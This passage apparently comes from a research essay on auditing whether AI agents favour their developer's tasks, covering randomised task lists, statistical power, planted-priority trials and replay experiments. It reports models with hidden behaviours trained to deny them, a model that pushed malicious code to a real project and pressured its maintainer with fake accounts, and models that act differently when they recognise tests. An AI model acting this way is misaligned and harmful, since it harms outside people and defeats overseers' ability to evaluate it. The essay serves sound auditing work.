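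Another litmus test had models choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum later. When the researchers varied the user's name across 36 versions of the prompt, the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the implied interest rate, and the name had no significant effect. Rewriting the instructions would be a harder test, because changing a name is a small change. There is also some early evidence that the scores generalise. Companies whose models favoured equal pay tended to have models that people had rated as leaning further towards the US Democratic Party, but this comparison covers only a handful of companies.

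None of these three studies uses task order as evidence. The locked door forces the model to get the key first, the block-building jobs have a natural sequence, and the manager assigns all four tasks in a round at once. But the competency and reliability scores can still be used in an audit of task order.

### Designing the audit

The auditor could write 60 task templates with a blank for a company's name, such as summarising a company's product announcement or checking its sales figures. For each run, the auditor draws six templates at random, puts the developer's name in two and the names of similar companies in the rest, randomises the stated durations, and shuffles the list. Without this variation, several explanations would fit the same completion orders. The tasks should not depend on one another, and no company's tasks should be more urgent than another's.

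Assigning company names to tasks at random is better than comparing real tasks that happen to benefit different companies, because random assignment balances out other differences between the tasks over many runs.

Next, the auditor runs the competency check by telling the agent to do the shortest task first, or to start with the tasks for a particular company. If the agent often fails, the order it follows on other lists is poor evidence of what it favours.

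In half of the main runs, the agent has enough time for all six tasks, and in the other half it has time for only three. If it does the developer's tasks early when it has time for all six and still does them when time is short, it probably favours them. If it does them early but drops them when time is short, it may just want to get them out of the way. It could also leave them until last when it has time for all six but always do them when time is short. An auditor who looked only at the runs with time for all six tasks would mistake this for indifference or dislike.

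A rank-ordered logit for the complete orders might be

log(weight) = a × (1 if the task is for the developer, otherwise 0) + b × (place in the remaining list) + c × log(duration) + d × (1 if it is the same kind of task as the last one, otherwise 0)

The value of a is the answer to the audit question. If a is 0.4, the developer's name multiplies a task's weight by about 1.5, so the agent would do the developer's task first in 60% of choices between two otherwise equal tasks. A second model with the same terms can predict which tasks the agent completes when time is short.

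The last step is to predict the order in which the agent completes tasks that the auditor did not use to fit the model. The predictions should be better with the term for the developer than without it. A large improvement is unlikely even if the preference is real. For a 60:40 preference between two tasks, the log-likelihood rises by only 0.02 per choice on average. Over 200 independent choices this adds up to about 4, which makes the observed choices about 55 times more probable with the term than without it.

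### How many runs

The number of runs an audit needs depends mainly on how small a preference the auditor wants to detect. The figures below are for one pair of tasks, using a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. They give the audit an 80% chance of detecting a preference of the stated size.

| Share of runs in which the favoured task comes first | Ratio of weights | Independent runs needed |
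|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 783 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 194 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 29 |

These figures come from the normal approximation, and an exact test needs somewhat more runs. They hold only if the auditor has removed any effect of position.

Runs are often not independent. If the auditor uses each list five times and results from the same list correlate at 0.3, the number of runs must be multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Detecting a 60:40 preference then takes about 427 runs instead of 194. For the same budget, an auditor therefore usually learns more from new lists than from repetitions.

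Testing every pair of tasks also requires many runs. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, and with a Bonferroni correction for that many tests, detecting a 60:40 preference in any particular pair takes about 420 runs. Asking one question about a whole class of tasks avoids this problem.

### Agents with planted priorities

An auditor can only measure how often this method misses a real priority, or finds one that isn't there, by testing it on agents whose priorities are already known. Researchers have built models of roughly this kind to test other auditing methods.

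In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained each behaviour in with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could only hold ordinary conversations, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, which used another model to write varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

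The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded about 85% of the time with models trained on documents but, by implication, only about 31% of the time with those trained on conversations. A trial that planted priorities in only one way could therefore make an audit look far more reliable than it is. AuditBench also measures misses but not false alarms, because every model had something to find and the investigator always made ten guesses.

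The AuditBench models, which each hide one of 14 behaviours, could be a starting point for testing audits of task order. For example, an auditor could give a model that secretly opposes AI regulation some tasks that support regulation, mixed with similar tasks on other subjects, and compare when it completes each kind. But if the order showed no pattern, the auditor wouldn't know whether the audit had failed or the behaviour didn't affect task order.

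Planting a priority would avoid this ambiguity. A separate team could train 20 agents on task orders generated from weights that favour one company, and another 20 on orders that follow only ordinary rules, such as shortest first or earliest deadline. Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with fictional characters suggests that this training should instil the priority, since models learned known preference weights from examples of choices alone. The auditor would then examine all 40 agents without knowing which had been trained to favour the company.

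Even this trial would give only rough estimates of the error rates. If the auditor found 16 of the 20 planted priorities, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 58% to 92%. If the auditor raised no false alarms on the other 20 agents, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 14%. The planted preferences should also vary in strength, because an audit that always detects a ratio of 10 to 1 may miss most ratios of 1.5 to 1.

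### Replaying a decision with different facts

An auditor can test an explanation for an agent's choice by returning to the moment before the decision, changing a fact and letting the agent continue. The UK AI Security Institute used this method to investigate a serious incident, though not one about task order.

In July 2026, while UK AISI was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated, real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so it might have wrongly believed they were not real.

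Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so it could not harm anyone. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt a real person.

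With about four additions, the model answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

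These results are strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 only lacked information. They don't show that it recognised the maintainer as real while it was attacking, because it sometimes kept reasoning that the maintainer was simulated even after the summary contradicted this. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, since the model's bad arguments always supported continuing the task. They suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks is responsible, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

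To apply the method to task order, the auditor saves the agent's record just before it picks a task, then changes one fact in a copy. The copy might state that the developer will never receive the finished work. The auditor replays both versions many times, since the agent's choice may vary even when nothing has changed. It takes about 58 replays of each version to detect a fall from 75% to 50% in how often the agent picks the developer's task. Järviniemi and colleagues added facts in random combinations, which suited their question of how much evidence the model needed. Changing one fact at a time makes it easier to tell which fact affects the agent's choice.

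### Agents that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being audited might choose an order that looks good. It could follow the user's list exactly, or put its developer's tasks last, and then go back to its usual habits after the audit.

Järviniemi and colleagues' results show how hard it is to rule out this problem. They also placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. The three newer models may be better behaved, but they were much more likely to recognise the scenarios as alignment tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

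A model's awareness of being tested is also hard to measure. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked about the scenario's purpose, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. The 2% figure excludes any suspicion the model didn't write down, and the researchers' question may have prompted some of the suspicion in the 45% figure.

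A model may also suspect that its environment is fake, which is a separate problem and can distort results in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes nothing is real may behave worse than it otherwise would. In an audit of task order, it might ignore deadlines and complete tasks in the order listed.

Wang and colleagues defend forced choices on the grounds that they rarely have an obvious right answer. The same defence applies to the order in which an agent completes six summaries and spreadsheets. It is less convincing if the agent notices its developer's name on every list, so some lists should leave the name out.

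The auditor can also test whether knowing about the evaluation changes the agent's task order, by telling the agent in a random half of runs that it is being evaluated. If the order differs between the two halves, the audit probably doesn't reflect what the agent does elsewhere. If not, being tested may not affect the order, or the agent may have suspected a test in both halves.

The audit is more convincing when it is run on real work. A company could shuffle the task lists its agent already receives, where the order doesn't matter to users, and compare the results with those from the artificial lists. The trial with planted priorities should also include some agents trained to hide their preference whenever a list looks like a test, because an audit that catches only agents that hide nothing would give false reassurance.

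### What the auditor can conclude

Suppose attaching the developer's name to a task raises its weight by half, and the effect also appears on new tasks and when time is short. The auditor can conclude that this agent, with these instructions and this surrounding program, tends to favour tasks that carry the name. Because the names were assigned at random, task length, difficulty and list position are not plausible explanations.

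The agent may have started with its developer's task for reasons other than wanting the developer to succeed. It may have seen the developer's name more often in training, much as GPT-OSS-20B had presumably seen many keys in games, or it may assume that the user works for the developer. Replays can help separate these explanations. If the agent still starts with the developer's task after learning that the developer will never receive the work, it is less likely to have a goal of helping the developer. If it stops doing so, and also helps the developer in other ways when task order makes no difference, the case for such a goal is much stronger.

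The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common such priorities are. Suppose 5% of agents favour their developers, and the audit detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 agents, it would flag 40 that have the preference and 95 that don't, so only about 30% of its positive results would be correct. An auditor who screens many agents should repeat the test on each flagged agent with new lists before making any accusation.

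A null result only limits how strong the preference could be. If the developer's task comes first in exactly half of 194 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 57%, which excludes a 60:40 preference but not a 55:45 one. A null result is also weak evidence against a preference if the agent failed the competency check, if the audit missed planted preferences of the same size, or if the agent seemed to know it was being tested.

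A null result also does not rule out goals that the task lists gave the agent no chance to pursue. An agent could do its developer's tasks in a neutral order and still write a more flattering summary of the developer's product than of a competitor's.
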